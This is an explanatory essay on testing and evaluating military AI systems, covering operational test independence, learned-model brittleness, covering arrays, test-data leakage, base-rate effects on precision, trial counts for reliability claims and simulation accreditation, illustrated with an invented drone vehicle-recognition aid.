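# Testing and evaluating military AI systems, and the use of expert advice from many disciplines

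## What military testing is for, and why AI makes it harder

Military test and evaluation establishes how equipment performs, in conditions like those of its intended use, before troops have to depend on it. It applies to rifles and radars as much as to software. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, guidance last updated in January 2026, describes it as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence about a system's behaviour and performance, used to understand and improve the system and to assure that it is safe and fit for purpose. Armed forces have built ranges, statistical methods and agencies for this work. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this work harder, mainly because developers produce the behaviour of much current AI by training a model on examples rather than by writing rules.

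An invented but ordinary example is a small reconnaissance drone that carries a camera and a computer. The computer runs an image-recognition model, which scores the objects in the video and draws a box round any that are probably military vehicles. An operator on the ground looks at the boxes and chooses which ones to report to headquarters. The system doesn't fire weapons, but a wrong box can eventually lead to the shelling of a farmer's lorry, and a column of tanks may go unreported if the model misses it.

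### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often conflate. Testing generates data under stated conditions, for example by flying a drone over forty parked vehicles at noon and recording which ones its software detects. Evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria, such as whether detecting thirty-four of the forty is enough. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system, weighing the evaluation alongside operational need, cost and schedule. An army may reasonably field an aid with a mediocre evaluation if its units have nothing better, or reject one with a good evaluation because it costs too much. A tester who softens an evaluation because the need is urgent takes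 over that authority's decision and hides the facts from it.

Verification asks whether a system meets its specification, and validation asks whether it does what its users need. Suppose the specification calls for the aid to find nine in ten vehicles in a set of daylight images. The aid can pass that check and still be useless to a platoon that patrols at dusk. Engineers apply both words to whole systems, although the glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Pentagon's general rulebook for operational testing, words its definitions for models and simulations only. (The department has since become the Department of War.)

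Developmental testing takes place while the system is still being built. Engineers and technicians do most of it, to find faults and check progress against the specification. Operational testing is done in the field with ordinary troops, to determine whether the system is fit for military use. Asman (1983) wrote in *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a Heritage Foundation paper, that an operational test should also show how much maintenance a weapon needs and whether tactics or organisation have to change to make use of it. Operational tests need to be realistic. *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance 3.0*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), calls for typical operators and maintainers, test articles representative of production, an adequate imitation of the threat, and end-to-end testing.

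### The four questions of an operational test

US operational testers ask up to four questions about a system, and the Department of Defense instruction defines each of them.

Effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in contested, congested and constrained environments. The definition is about the unit, so the aid adds nothing to effectiveness if a platoon with it finds no more of the enemy than a platoon without it, however well the model recognises vehicles. Suitability is the degree to which troops can deploy the system and keep it working in the field. It includes reliability, maintenance, logistics, training, safety and the human interface, so it would cover whether the drone's battery lasts with the model running and whether a corporal can reload the software in a tent.

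Survivability is the degree to which the system and its users can come through an attack and resume the mission. The attack may be a missile strike, jamming or a cyberattack. For AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds data poisoning (tampering with the data used to build the model) and evasion (deceiving the finished model). Lethality, which testers evaluate only where it applies, is the degree to which an offensive capability can destroy or degrade a target's critical functions. The evaluation includes collateral damage. The vehicle aid has no warhead, so testers would evaluate the lethality of the weapons that fire on what it marks.

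### Why Congress made the testers independent

Until late 1983, one Pentagon director was the focal point for both developmental and operational tests, according to the Department of Defense's test report for that fiscal year. Asman writes that this director answered to the under secretary responsible for developing the weapons, and quotes a congressional staffer who compared the department to students who write and mark their own exams. The individual services already had test agencies separate from their development commands, so the conflict of interest seems to have been strongest among the top officials who passed results on to Congress.

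Some of the evidence that this did harm came from Congress's own auditors. GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, testimony from June 1983, reported that the department was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how they performed. Much of the trouble was a shortage of equipment, especially aerial targets and simulators of enemy electronic warfare. But the auditors also worried that decision makers under pressure were giving test results too little weight, and they found that the summaries sent to Congress left out results and known weaknesses. Asman's account, which is advocacy and gives few details, describes tests against easy targets and standards that officials lowered when a weapon failed to meet them.

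Congress responded in 1983 by creating the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office opened that November. *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*, an article from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes the aim as permanent protection from the pressures of the procurement bureaucracy. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable when typical military users operate it. It makes the Director independent of the officials who buy and develop weapons, lets the Director take matters directly to the Secretary, and limits the Director's role in developmental testing to giving advice. Another section of Title 10, dating from 1989, requires that Congress receive the Director's report on a major programme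 in exactly the same form as the Secretary does, which directly addresses the auditors' complaint about omissions.

Opponents of the office feared another layer of bureaucracy and longer delays. Asman replied that it would hold up only weapons that do not work, but a sound weapon also has to wait for its test. Independence does not supply the missing targets and simulators either. It can, however, limit developers' control over how hard their system is tested and what is reported, which matters at least as much when few people outside the developer's team understand the system.

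### What changes when behaviour comes from data

Much AI poses no special problem for testers. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) classes programs with hand-written rules, such as expert systems, as "just software", to which standard software tests apply. Machine learning is harder to test. To make the vehicle aid, developers collect images with labels (this patch is a tank, that one is a bus), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs match the labels well. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no plain meaning, and no line of code defines a tank as having a turret.

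So testers cannot read the model as they might read source code. At a 2022 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), Dave Coppler of the US Air Force's 46th Test Squadron said that testers have no idea how to look inside an algorithm unless it has hooks built into it. Chad Bieber, of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, pointed out that adding instruments afterwards might change how the software runs.

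Testers cannot try every condition, so they try some and infer the rest, and they need a reason to trust the inference. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, compares this with flight testing. Aerospace engineers know which factors drive an aircraft's performance, so they can fly it at a few points near its limits and estimate how it performs between them. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from imprecise measurement. With an opaque model, testers do not know whether the factors they varied are the ones that drive its outputs, and the usual error bars do not account for that. The study also contrasts a landmine with a robot sentry. Both select targets without an operator, but everyone knows what sets off a pressure mine, so nobody needs a trial to learn that it cannot tell a valid target from an invalid one. With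 the sentry, testers have to find out which cues it uses.

A model can learn the wrong cue and still pass its tests. Porter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained on roads where the edge usually comes with a rise in the ground, such as a kerb or a bank. The car appears to detect road edges perfectly well, but it drives off a cliff because the ground doesn't rise there. The vehicle aid could fail in the same way if most of the tanks in its training images stood on churned mud. It might respond to the mud, score well on further images from the same ranges, and then miss tanks on tarmac. Testers might not have listed either surface as a test condition. The Pentagon's AI manual describes the general problem as a strong but hard-to-anticipate dependence on the surrounding system and the operating conditions.

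Porter and colleagues conclude that unpredictable behaviour may be a bigger problem in the long run than bad behaviour that testers can explain. A commander can plan around an aid that always fails in fog. But if a model surprises testers, even by doing better than expected, they are wrong about what drives its behaviour, and their inferences about untested conditions are also in doubt. This seems right as a rule for testers, though it is less reassuring when the aid predictably fails at the task the unit needs it for.

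Small changes in the input can also have large effects. Classical test design takes one representative from each class of similar inputs and adds cases at the borders between classes. This works when testers know where the borders are, which they may not with a learned model. A lower sun or a strip of netting could make the model miss an object it would otherwise detect confidently.

Repeating a trial can also be difficult. A finished image model will normally give the same output for the same image, but training involves chance, and the Department of Defense manual warns that several training runs on the same data can produce different models. Test results for one version are therefore weak evidence about a retrained version, even if the data has not changed. Language models can vary even without retraining. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which the models' answers varied substantially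 from run to run under settings that users expected to remove all variation.

An AI system's performance can also change after delivery. The UK Ministry of Defence expects some software-defined or highly automated systems to need updates within minutes or hours, and field trials can't be completed that quickly. Even without an update, performance can decline because the enemy repaints its vehicles or the season changes, a problem testers call drift.

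### What older systems already had

Many of these problems are older than AI. Nobody has ever tested a complex weapon exhaustively, and Richard and colleagues repeat the old maxim that testing can reveal faults but never prove there are none. Missiles vary from shot to shot, and statisticians have long had methods for handling that variation. Conventional software also changes after delivery. Under the Pentagon's general instruction, which covers systems without AI, testers review earlier data that later hardware or software changes may have made invalid. Operators misread displays long before any display used a learned model. Even the black-box problem is partly an old one, since commercial secrecy can stop testers from examining a system they would otherwise understand, and Porter and colleagues report that this had already happened with several systems.

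The bigger difference with AI is that test results are harder to extend to untested conditions. When an older targeting sensor failed in unexpected weather, engineers could often trace the fault to a physical cause or a line of code and work out where else it would appear. With a learned model, they may only be able to record the failure, retrain the model, and test again.

### How the vehicle aid could fail

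Jane Pinelis, who also spoke for the Pentagon's chief AI office at the National Academies workshop, described AI testing as four steps. Testers run the model on reserved data in a laboratory, then put it into the larger system, then add the human, and finally hold an operational test. The vehicle aid can fail at any of these steps.

| Level | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Model | It misses vehicles under nets, in snow or from a steep angle. It marks tractors as military. It gives wrong answers high scores. It responds to a background cue such as mud, or a painted pattern defeats it. |
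| System | Compressing the model to fit the drone's computer costs accuracy. A new camera or engine vibration alters the image. The box appears late and sits beside the vehicle. Jamming cuts the video link. |
| Operator | The operator relies on the boxes and stops searching the rest of the screen, or ignores them after too many false alarms. Nothing on the display shows that the drone has left its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the aid is supposed to work. |
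| Mission | Headquarters receives more reports than it can check. The enemy puts out decoys or moves its troops in civilian lorries. A wrong mark leads to a strike on civilians. |

A good result at one level may mean little at the next. Testers commonly report recall, the share of real military vehicles that the model marks, and precision, the share of its marks that are correct. Suppose the aid marks 95 per cent of military vehicles and mistakenly marks 1 per cent of civilian ones. On a laboratory set with 1,000 of each, it makes 950 correct marks and 10 false ones, a precision of about 99 per cent. Over a district with 20 military vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones, the same error rates produce 19 correct marks and 20 false ones. More than half the marks are then wrong, and an operator who notices may well stop checking them.

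## Choosing test data and deciding how many trials are enough

A test score holds for the conditions in which testers obtained it. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that did well in perfect conditions but poorly in a new setting, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. Fudzilla's *AI is rubbish at killing people* (2021) reports that the program first worked on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, and was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time. Testers cannot tell from this figure why the program failed, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. They can avoid this problem by listing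 the conditions that might matter and varying them in combinations that allow each condition's effect to be measured separately.

### From an operating envelope to a list of flights

Suppose the developer claims that the vehicle aid works at ranges up to two kilometres, in daylight and at dusk, in clear weather and rain, over open and wooded ground, and against an enemy who uses decoys. These conditions make up its operating envelope. Testers treat each condition as a factor and give it a few values, or levels. For range, someone has to decide where "near" ends and "far" begins, and a badly placed boundary can hide a sudden drop in performance.

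Five factors with two levels each make 32 combinations, and with four levels each they make 1,024. Some combinations may be impossible. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example in which only 34 of 36 combinations can occur. Testers should exclude impossible combinations when they calculate how much of the envelope they have covered.

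If the budget doesn't cover all 32 flights, testers can use a designed experiment to choose 16 from which they can still estimate how much each factor matters and how each pair of factors acts together. The drawback is aliasing, which means that two effects always appear together in the data and testers can't separate them. In the 16-flight design, the joint effect of range and light is aliased with the joint effect of weather, terrain and decoys. Testers accept this because they expect three-way effects to be small, but that assumption may be wrong for a learned model.

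Combinatorial testing needs fewer trials still, because it looks for faults and does not try to estimate effects. Its premise, which Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, take from experience with ordinary software, is that interactions among a small number of components cause nearly all failures. Testers therefore choose a number t, usually two or three, and build a covering array, a list of trials in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once. For the vehicle aid and t = 2, six flights are enough:

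| Flight | Range | Light | Weather | Ground | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | near | daylight | clear | open | no |
| 2 | far | daylight | clear | wooded | yes |
| 3 | far | dusk | clear | open | yes |
| 4 | far | dusk | rain | open | no |
| 5 | near | dusk | rain | wooded | no |
| 6 | near | daylight | rain | wooded | yes |

Any two columns contain all four pairings of their levels, so the flights cover all 40 pairs. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, explain that the number of rows grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. With ten two-level factors, six flights would still cover every pair, while testing every combination would take 1,024 flights.

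No flight in the same table combines long range, rain and decoys, so the tests will miss a fault that occurs only when all three are present. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), which proposes covering arrays for the object detectors in cars, acknowledges this limit. Diagnosis is also hard. If the aid fails only on flights 2 and 3, the cause could be decoys at long range, decoys in clear weather, or long range in clear weather, because each of these pairs occurs on those two flights and no others. It seems sensible to use a covering array to search for faults in few flights, and then to run a designed experiment on the factors that gave trouble.

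Before the first flight, testers write down what they will measure and what result counts as a pass. A continuous measurement usually yields more information per flight than a yes or no, so it is worth recording the distance at which the aid first marks a tank as well as whether it marks the tank at all. Testers fly the list in random order so that gradual changes, such as an operator's growing skill, do not coincide with changes in one of the factors. Afterwards they fit a statistical model, often a logistic regression, to estimate how each condition changes the chance of a detection.

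The overall average can be misleading, because a test plan does not mix conditions in the proportions that troops will meet. Three of the six flights take place at dusk. If the aid finds 95 per cent of vehicles in daylight and 60 per cent at dusk, the plain average is 77.5 per cent, but a platoon that runs four-fifths of its patrols at dusk should expect it to find 67 per cent.

### Four datasets and who may see them

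Flights are expensive, so testers do much of their work on the model with stored images. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI divides these into four datasets and controls who has access to them. ("Validation" in the table has the machine-learning sense, a check during training, and not the sense of meeting users' needs.)

| Dataset | What it is for | Who holds it |
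|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers fit the model to it. Nobody may use it to judge operational performance. | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Developers check how well the model is learning and adjust the settings of the training process. It comes from the same population as the training data. | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Developers and testers measure the trained model on the same images, so that their results agree. | Both |
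| Independent test | Operational testers judge the model on images that it has never met, including new conditions and faulty inputs. | Testers only |

The programme manager and the test organisations set up a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data. The test organisations may study the developer's data, but they hold back an independent set that the developer is not supposed to study.

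Leakage is any route by which information about the test images reaches the model or the people who build it. A drone video contains thousands of nearly identical frames. If a developer splits them at random between training and test sets, the model is tested on frames almost identical to those it trained on, and it can score well by remembering a particular tank on a particular track. The manual forbids any common instance between the independent set and the others, but neighbouring frames are technically different instances. Testers therefore need to avoid splitting footage from the same flight, and preferably from the same site, between the independent set and the others.

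Scores can also overstate a model's ability even if it never trained on the test images. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of the aid, each of which truly detects 80 per cent of vehicles, and tries them all on a test set of 100 images. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of four percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will on average score about 87 per cent. A developer who honestly reports that score will still overstate the version's ability by about seven points. Testers therefore need a dataset that developers never see. Even that dataset becomes less useful as testers report which images the model got wrong, so the manual expects the independent set to grow over time.

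The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook for developmental testers describes a looser practice, in which developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their original data for testing and may split independent test sets off from that portion. Even if such a set is kept secret, it can share every flaw of the training data, such as any churned mud that appears under the tanks. Images that testers collect themselves, at other places and in another season, are much better evidence for an operational test.

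### Measures, thresholds and rare targets

Testers can carry recall (the share of real targets that the aid marks) from a laboratory set to a battlefield if the targets look alike. They cannot do this with precision (the share of its marks that are correct), which, as in the district with 20 military vehicles, also depends on how common targets are. If r is recall, f the false-alarm rate (the share of other objects that the aid wrongly marks) and p the share of objects that are real targets, then

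precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose an aid has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and 1 per cent of the objects in an area are real targets. Among 10,000 objects, the aid marks 95 of the 100 targets and 495 of the 9,900 other objects. Its precision is 95/590, or about 16 per cent, so roughly five marks in six are wrong. The developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 per cent for half the marks to be correct, and to about 0.1 per cent for nine in ten to be correct.

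Accuracy, the share of all objects that the model classifies correctly, does not reveal the problem. The aid in this example is 95 per cent accurate, but a program that never marked anything would be 99 per cent accurate. The guidebook makes the same point with an imaginary program that always predicts no terrorist attack.

Developers can trade precision against recall by changing the score at which the model draws a box. A common summary, the F1 score, combines the two into one number and treats them as equally important, but according to the guidebook, commanders on most real missions do not. A unit that uses the aid to warn of an armoured attack may tolerate many false marks, while one that uses it to choose artillery targets should not. It is better to set separate minimums for precision and recall, and testers need to ask the users what these are.

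Ordinary scoring also counts every mistake as one error, although confusing a tank with another armoured vehicle is usually less serious than confusing it with a bus. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a report for the Pentagon's operational test office, describes scoring methods that arrange the classes in a tree and give partial credit for near misses. The researchers compared five such methods on four artificial models, including a "cautious" one that stopped at a general label such as "vehicle" and an "aggressive" one that named an exact type. Which of these two scored higher depended on the weights the researchers gave to the tree's branches. The weights are judgements about harm, so testers should agree them with users before they see the results.

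A threshold also has to allow for chance. If a system makes 90 detections in 100 independent trials, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 82 and 95 per cent. A requirement to "detect 90 per cent" is therefore incomplete unless it includes how sure testers must be that the true rate is that high.

### How many trials without a failure

For a dangerous failure, the usual question is how many successes in a row would justify a claim of high reliability. Let R be the chance that the system succeeds on one trial. If trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is R to the power n. Suppose testers want to show that R is at least 99 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. They choose n large enough that a system with R of only 0.99 would get through without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time:

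0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1.

Testers need 299 independent trials with no failures to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system is at least 99 per cent reliable. The same calculation gives 29 trials for 90 per cent reliability, 59 for 95 per cent and 2,995 for 99.9 per cent. Reducing the allowed failure rate to a tenth requires about ten times as many trials.

The rule can also reject good systems. A system with a true reliability of 99.5 per cent fails half as often as the requirement allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testers can allow one failure and keep the same confidence only if they decide to do so before testing starts and run 473 trials.

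Trial counts this large are feasible for a model that processes stored images, and simulated trials can add to them to the extent that the simulator resembles the field. They are mostly impractical when an operator takes part, because, as *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) points out, people can run only a small number of cases. The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. If 290 of the 299 trials took place in daylight, they provide almost no evidence about performance at dusk.

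### Why a thousand images may count as 39

The calculation assumed independent trials, but images from one flight are not independent because they share the weather, the camera, the ground and often the same few vehicles. If the aid misses a tank in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

Statisticians express this with a correlation, ρ, between the results for two images from the same flight. Suppose each result has variance σ² and a flight yields m images. The variance of their average is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

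[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets on the right is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the number of independent images that would carry the same information. With 20 flights of 50 images each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 images carry as much information as 1,000/25.5, or about 39, independent images.

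The number of independent images limits what the testers can claim. If the aid detects 90 per cent of vehicles, the margin of error would be about two percentage points with 1,000 independent images, but it is more than nine with 39. If the aid makes no mistakes, the testers could claim 99.7 per cent reliability with 1,000 independent images, but they can claim only roughly 93 per cent with 39.

More images from the same flights barely help. With a correlation of 0.5, a flight can never be worth more than two independent images, however long the camera runs. Ten images from each of the 20 flights are worth about 36 independent images, so the other 800 add the equivalent of only three more. To reach 299, the testers would need at least 150 flights. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and testers have to estimate the real value from the data, which is difficult with few flights. Even a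 rough estimate is better than assuming zero, as testers do when they put the number of images directly into the formula for independent trials.

### A published test of which factors matter

The quality of a test plan depends on its list of factors. Researchers at Virginia Tech developed a way to check such a list for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to imagery, and first used it on restricted radar images. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's report describes how they repeated the experiment on RarePlanes, an open collection of satellite images of aircraft.

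They chose five factors: image resolution, biome (the type of landscape), hour of day, season, and how far from straight down the satellite was looking. They added a control factor with random values, which could have no real effect. Then they trained 31 copies of YOLOv8, a small object detector, leaving one level of one factor out of each training set, for example all the winter images. They kept the training set size and the settings the same. They tested all the models on a common set of images that contained every level in roughly equal numbers, and compared each model's results on images with and without the level left out of its training. A large gap suggests that the factor belongs in the operating envelope.

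Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) give the p-values in their talk *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, which has the same title as the paper by Cody and colleagues. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect.

| Factor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biome | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
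| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Resolution | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Season | 0.15 | 0.038 |
| Viewing angle | 0.64 | 0.24 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, biome, hour of day and resolution had a significant effect on both measures, season affected only recall, and viewing angle affected neither. The random control had no significant effect, as expected. But because the researchers tested five factors at once, a cautious analyst would ask for a p-value below 0.01, and only biome and hour of day meet that standard. The analysis also weighted results by the number of test items. If many of these items came from the same scenes, the true p-values are larger, for the same reason that 1,000 images counted as only 39.

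The result for viewing angle shows why testers should not copy a list of factors from one system to another. Angle made no detectable difference to these detectors, which processed only satellite images, but a change of angle was one suspected cause when the Air Force's missile recogniser failed. The method also requires training a separate model for each left-out level, and the report concedes that the number of models becomes unmanageable once testers want to leave out combinations of levels.

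### Measuring whether a test set is adequate

With ordinary software, testers can measure how much of the code their tests have run. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) note in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that life-critical aviation software must meet a strict standard of this kind, but that the standard does not suit neural networks, where the input matters more than the path through the code. Some researchers have instead measured neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that the tests activate. *M³-Test* (2026) reports that, in later evaluations, tests with higher neuron coverage did not always find more defects. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) adds that counting combinations of neurons is very demanding for large models.

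The Pentagon's AI manual suggests measuring the test data to judge whether they are adequate. Its example criteria are the distance between the test and training sets and whether the data include feature interactions that occur in the operational environment.

Testers calculate interaction coverage by counting the valid t-way combinations that appear in the dataset and dividing by the number that could appear. The six flights in the table above cover all 40 valid pairs. Without flight 6, no flight combines decoys with short range, decoys with rain, or daylight with rain, and coverage falls to 37 out of 40. A related measure is the share of combinations in the deployment data that are missing from the training data. Testers can use it to spot potential problems before anyone runs the model.

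Lanus and colleagues tested models on aircraft in satellite images of California. A model trained on images from the south of the state did worse in the north, while one trained in the north did not lose performance in the south. The northern images contained 98 per cent of the pairs found in the southern ones, but the southern images contained only 88 per cent of the northern pairs. The measure was consistent with the difference in performance, though the example compares only two regions.

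Cody and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and then tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its position on a map of image similarity made by another network. At a rotation of 15 degrees, the model correctly classified 96 per cent of images whose pairs of factor values had all appeared in training, and 81 per cent of images with at least one new pair. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49 and 18 per cent. The paper presents these results as a rebuttal of critics who had argued that coverage is unrelated to errors on natural images.

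This is only a partial rebuttal. Images with new combinations were harder for the model, but when the images were rotated 45 degrees, more than 8,300 of the 10,000 still counted as covered, and the model got half of those wrong. Coverage did not reveal the problem because rotation was not one of the four factors. The similarity map, which was one of them, picked up some of rotation's effect. In early experiments without the map, the researchers found no correlation between coverage and error. Lanus and Freeman warn that leaving out important factors, or including irrelevant ones, can make coverage figures misleading.

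The coverage figure also depends on how testers define the factors. *M³-Test* deals with models that answer questions about images, and its testers alter both the image and the wording of the question. If they treat the altered images as levels of one factor and the altered wordings as levels of another, full pairwise coverage requires testing every image with every wording. If they instead describe each alteration by its type and strength, a much smaller test set achieves the same score. This kind of coverage also normally counts only whether a combination appears, so a thousand images of a tank at dusk add no more to the score than one does.

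Measures of distance compare how often values occur in the test data with how often they should occur. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, studied 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters between aircraft. They divided the range of relative altitudes into 100 bins and found data in about 90 per cent of them. But the proportions were badly wrong, because in most encounters the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other in altitude, while the intended distribution extended to 2,800 feet in either direction.

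They then measured the mismatch in three ways. The chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution, proved useless because even tiny deviations are statistically significant in a sample this large. It rejected even a variable that matched its target almost perfectly. Kullback-Leibler divergence, which adds up the differences between two distributions on a logarithmic scale, gave the altitude data 1.04, a clear fail under the researchers' grading. Cramér's V, which corrects the chi-squared statistic for sample size, gave 0.17, which counts as good. The researchers adapted the grade boundaries from statistical conventions, and European aviation regulators have set none. The target distribution for altitude was itself an expert assumption.

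A test set's distance from the training data also needs interpretation. A test set very close to the training data mostly checks whether the model has learned that data, and one very far away may contain scenes that no unit will ever encounter. The documentation for a dataset-checking tool, DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, leaves it partly to users to judge from their knowledge of the domain whether the data is representative. Adequacy measures are most useful for finding gaps, since a low score is a good reason to collect more data but a high score is only weak evidence that the test was good enough.

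### Stopping early and using earlier evidence

All the plans so far fix the number of trials in advance. A sequential design lets testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A fixed plan needs 50 trials to tell a system that succeeds 95 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, with at most a 5 per cent risk of error either way. In the standard sequential test for the same task, each result changes a running total by the logarithm of how many times more likely that result is from the 95 per cent system than from the 80 per cent system. A success adds ln(0.95/0.80), or 0.17, and a failure subtracts 1.39. The testers accept the system if the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and reject it if the total falls to −2.94. Eighteen successes in a row are enough to accept, each failure raises the number of successes needed by about eight, and a third failure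 within the first ten trials means rejection. A system that succeeds 95 per cent of the time will need roughly 30 trials on average.

This assumes that trials are independent, that the chance of success stays constant, and that testers fix the stopping rule beforehand. If they fly in all the easy conditions first, the test may stop before they reach the hard ones. Testers who check the results of an ordinary test after every flight, and stop when they like the result, will pass bad systems far more often than they think.

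An adaptive design changes which trials are run as well as how many. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center recommends it for electronic-warfare systems that learn. Tests of these systems are expensive, typically last a few weeks, and allow a couple of thousand runs. Testers first sample the range of conditions sparsely, then add trials where the results vary most or the errors are largest. They learn more about the weak spots, but difficult conditions are over-represented, so the raw average understates performance and testers have to reweight it. They must also assume that the first trials came close enough to every weak spot to give a hint of it. The center's report leaves the question of when to stop testing to further research.

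Bayesian designs start with a probability distribution for the system's reliability and update it after each trial. If testers begin by treating every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, they need 298 trials without a failure, almost the same as the 299 above, before they can put a 95 per cent probability on a reliability above 99 per cent. Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new trials, and the AI manual tells testers to make the most of all relevant data, including the contractor's. If the developer has already run 200 trials without a failure and testers count them in full, they need 98 more without a failure. If they count each as half a trial, they need 198.

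How many trials are enough depends largely on how far testers trust the earlier trials. Giving those trials full weight assumes that the developer ran them on the same system, in conditions as hard as those of the operational test, and reported every failure. Trials from before the model's last retraining may deserve little weight or none. Testers should publish their results under several weightings of the earlier trials, so that readers can see how much of the confidence comes from the testers' own trials.

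## Simulation, field trials and testing against an adversary

Few programmes can afford the hundreds of flights needed to support a demanding reliability claim, so testers run many of them in simulation. A simulated flight costs very little and endangers nobody, but testers still need real flights to find out how closely the simulation matches them.

### Live, virtual and constructive testing

Military testers classify trials by which parts are real. In a live trial, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual trial, real people operate simulated equipment, as a pilot does in a flight simulator. In a constructive trial, the people are simulated too, and a computer can run a whole battle unattended. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to begin with mostly constructive trials and add virtual and live parts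 as the system matures.

| Kind of trial | What it can show about the vehicle aid | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | Which of thousands of combinations of light, range and terrain cause misses | Whether real tanks look like the simulated ones |
| Virtual | Whether an operator at a real screen notices a false box | Whether the operator would notice it when cold, tired and under fire |
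| Live | How the aid performs with a real camera, engine vibration and radio link | Rare or dangerous conditions that testers can't arrange |

Testers can also mix the three in one trial. A real drone might fly over an empty range while a computer inserts simulated tanks into its video. This tests the aircraft and the radio link under real conditions, but how well it tests tank recognition depends on how realistic the simulated tanks are.

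Constructive trials are appealing largely because they can run faster than real time, but the guidebook warns that some autonomy software runs properly only at normal speed. For example, if the aid skips video frames when its computer is busy, a simulator that waits for the aid to finish each frame will never reveal the problem.

### How a simulation earns accreditation

Before testers rely on a simulation, they verify, validate and accredit it, a process covered by Pentagon instruction 5000.61. Verification might include checking that a simulated camera with a specified 10-degree field of view shows a strip of ground about 350 metres wide at a range of two kilometres. Validation means checking that the simulation matches the real world closely enough for its intended use, mainly by comparing its results with physical tests. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulation is acceptable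 for a particular purpose.

Whether a simulator is good enough depends on the purpose of the test. One that can show whether a drone stays inside its airspace may be useless for testing whether it recognizes tanks, because the simulated tanks may not look realistic enough. Testers should therefore write down the question, the features of the world that affect the answer and how much error they can tolerate before they compare the simulator with the real world. The guidebook also recommends using government-owned simulators, which are independent of the developer's goals, and running the exact software that the real system uses.

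A simulation of how an aircraft flies is much easier to validate than a simulation of how a tank looks to a learned recogniser. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a simulation of a modified F-16. Engineers had built the simulation from flight-test data by joining simple models of how the jet responds in different flight conditions. They know which measurements such a model needs, but nobody has a comparable list of everything about a tank's appearance that might affect a recogniser.

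### When the simulator shares the model's mistake

Suppose a developer has too few infrared images of tanks and generates more with a graphics program that gives every tank a hot engine. The model learns to recognise tanks by the hot patch. The testers have their own simulator, but it draws on the same library of tanks, and the model finds 95 per cent of them. In the field, a tank parked overnight may be as cold as the ground, and the model misses it. The simulated test did not reveal this flaw because both teams assumed that tanks have hot engines.

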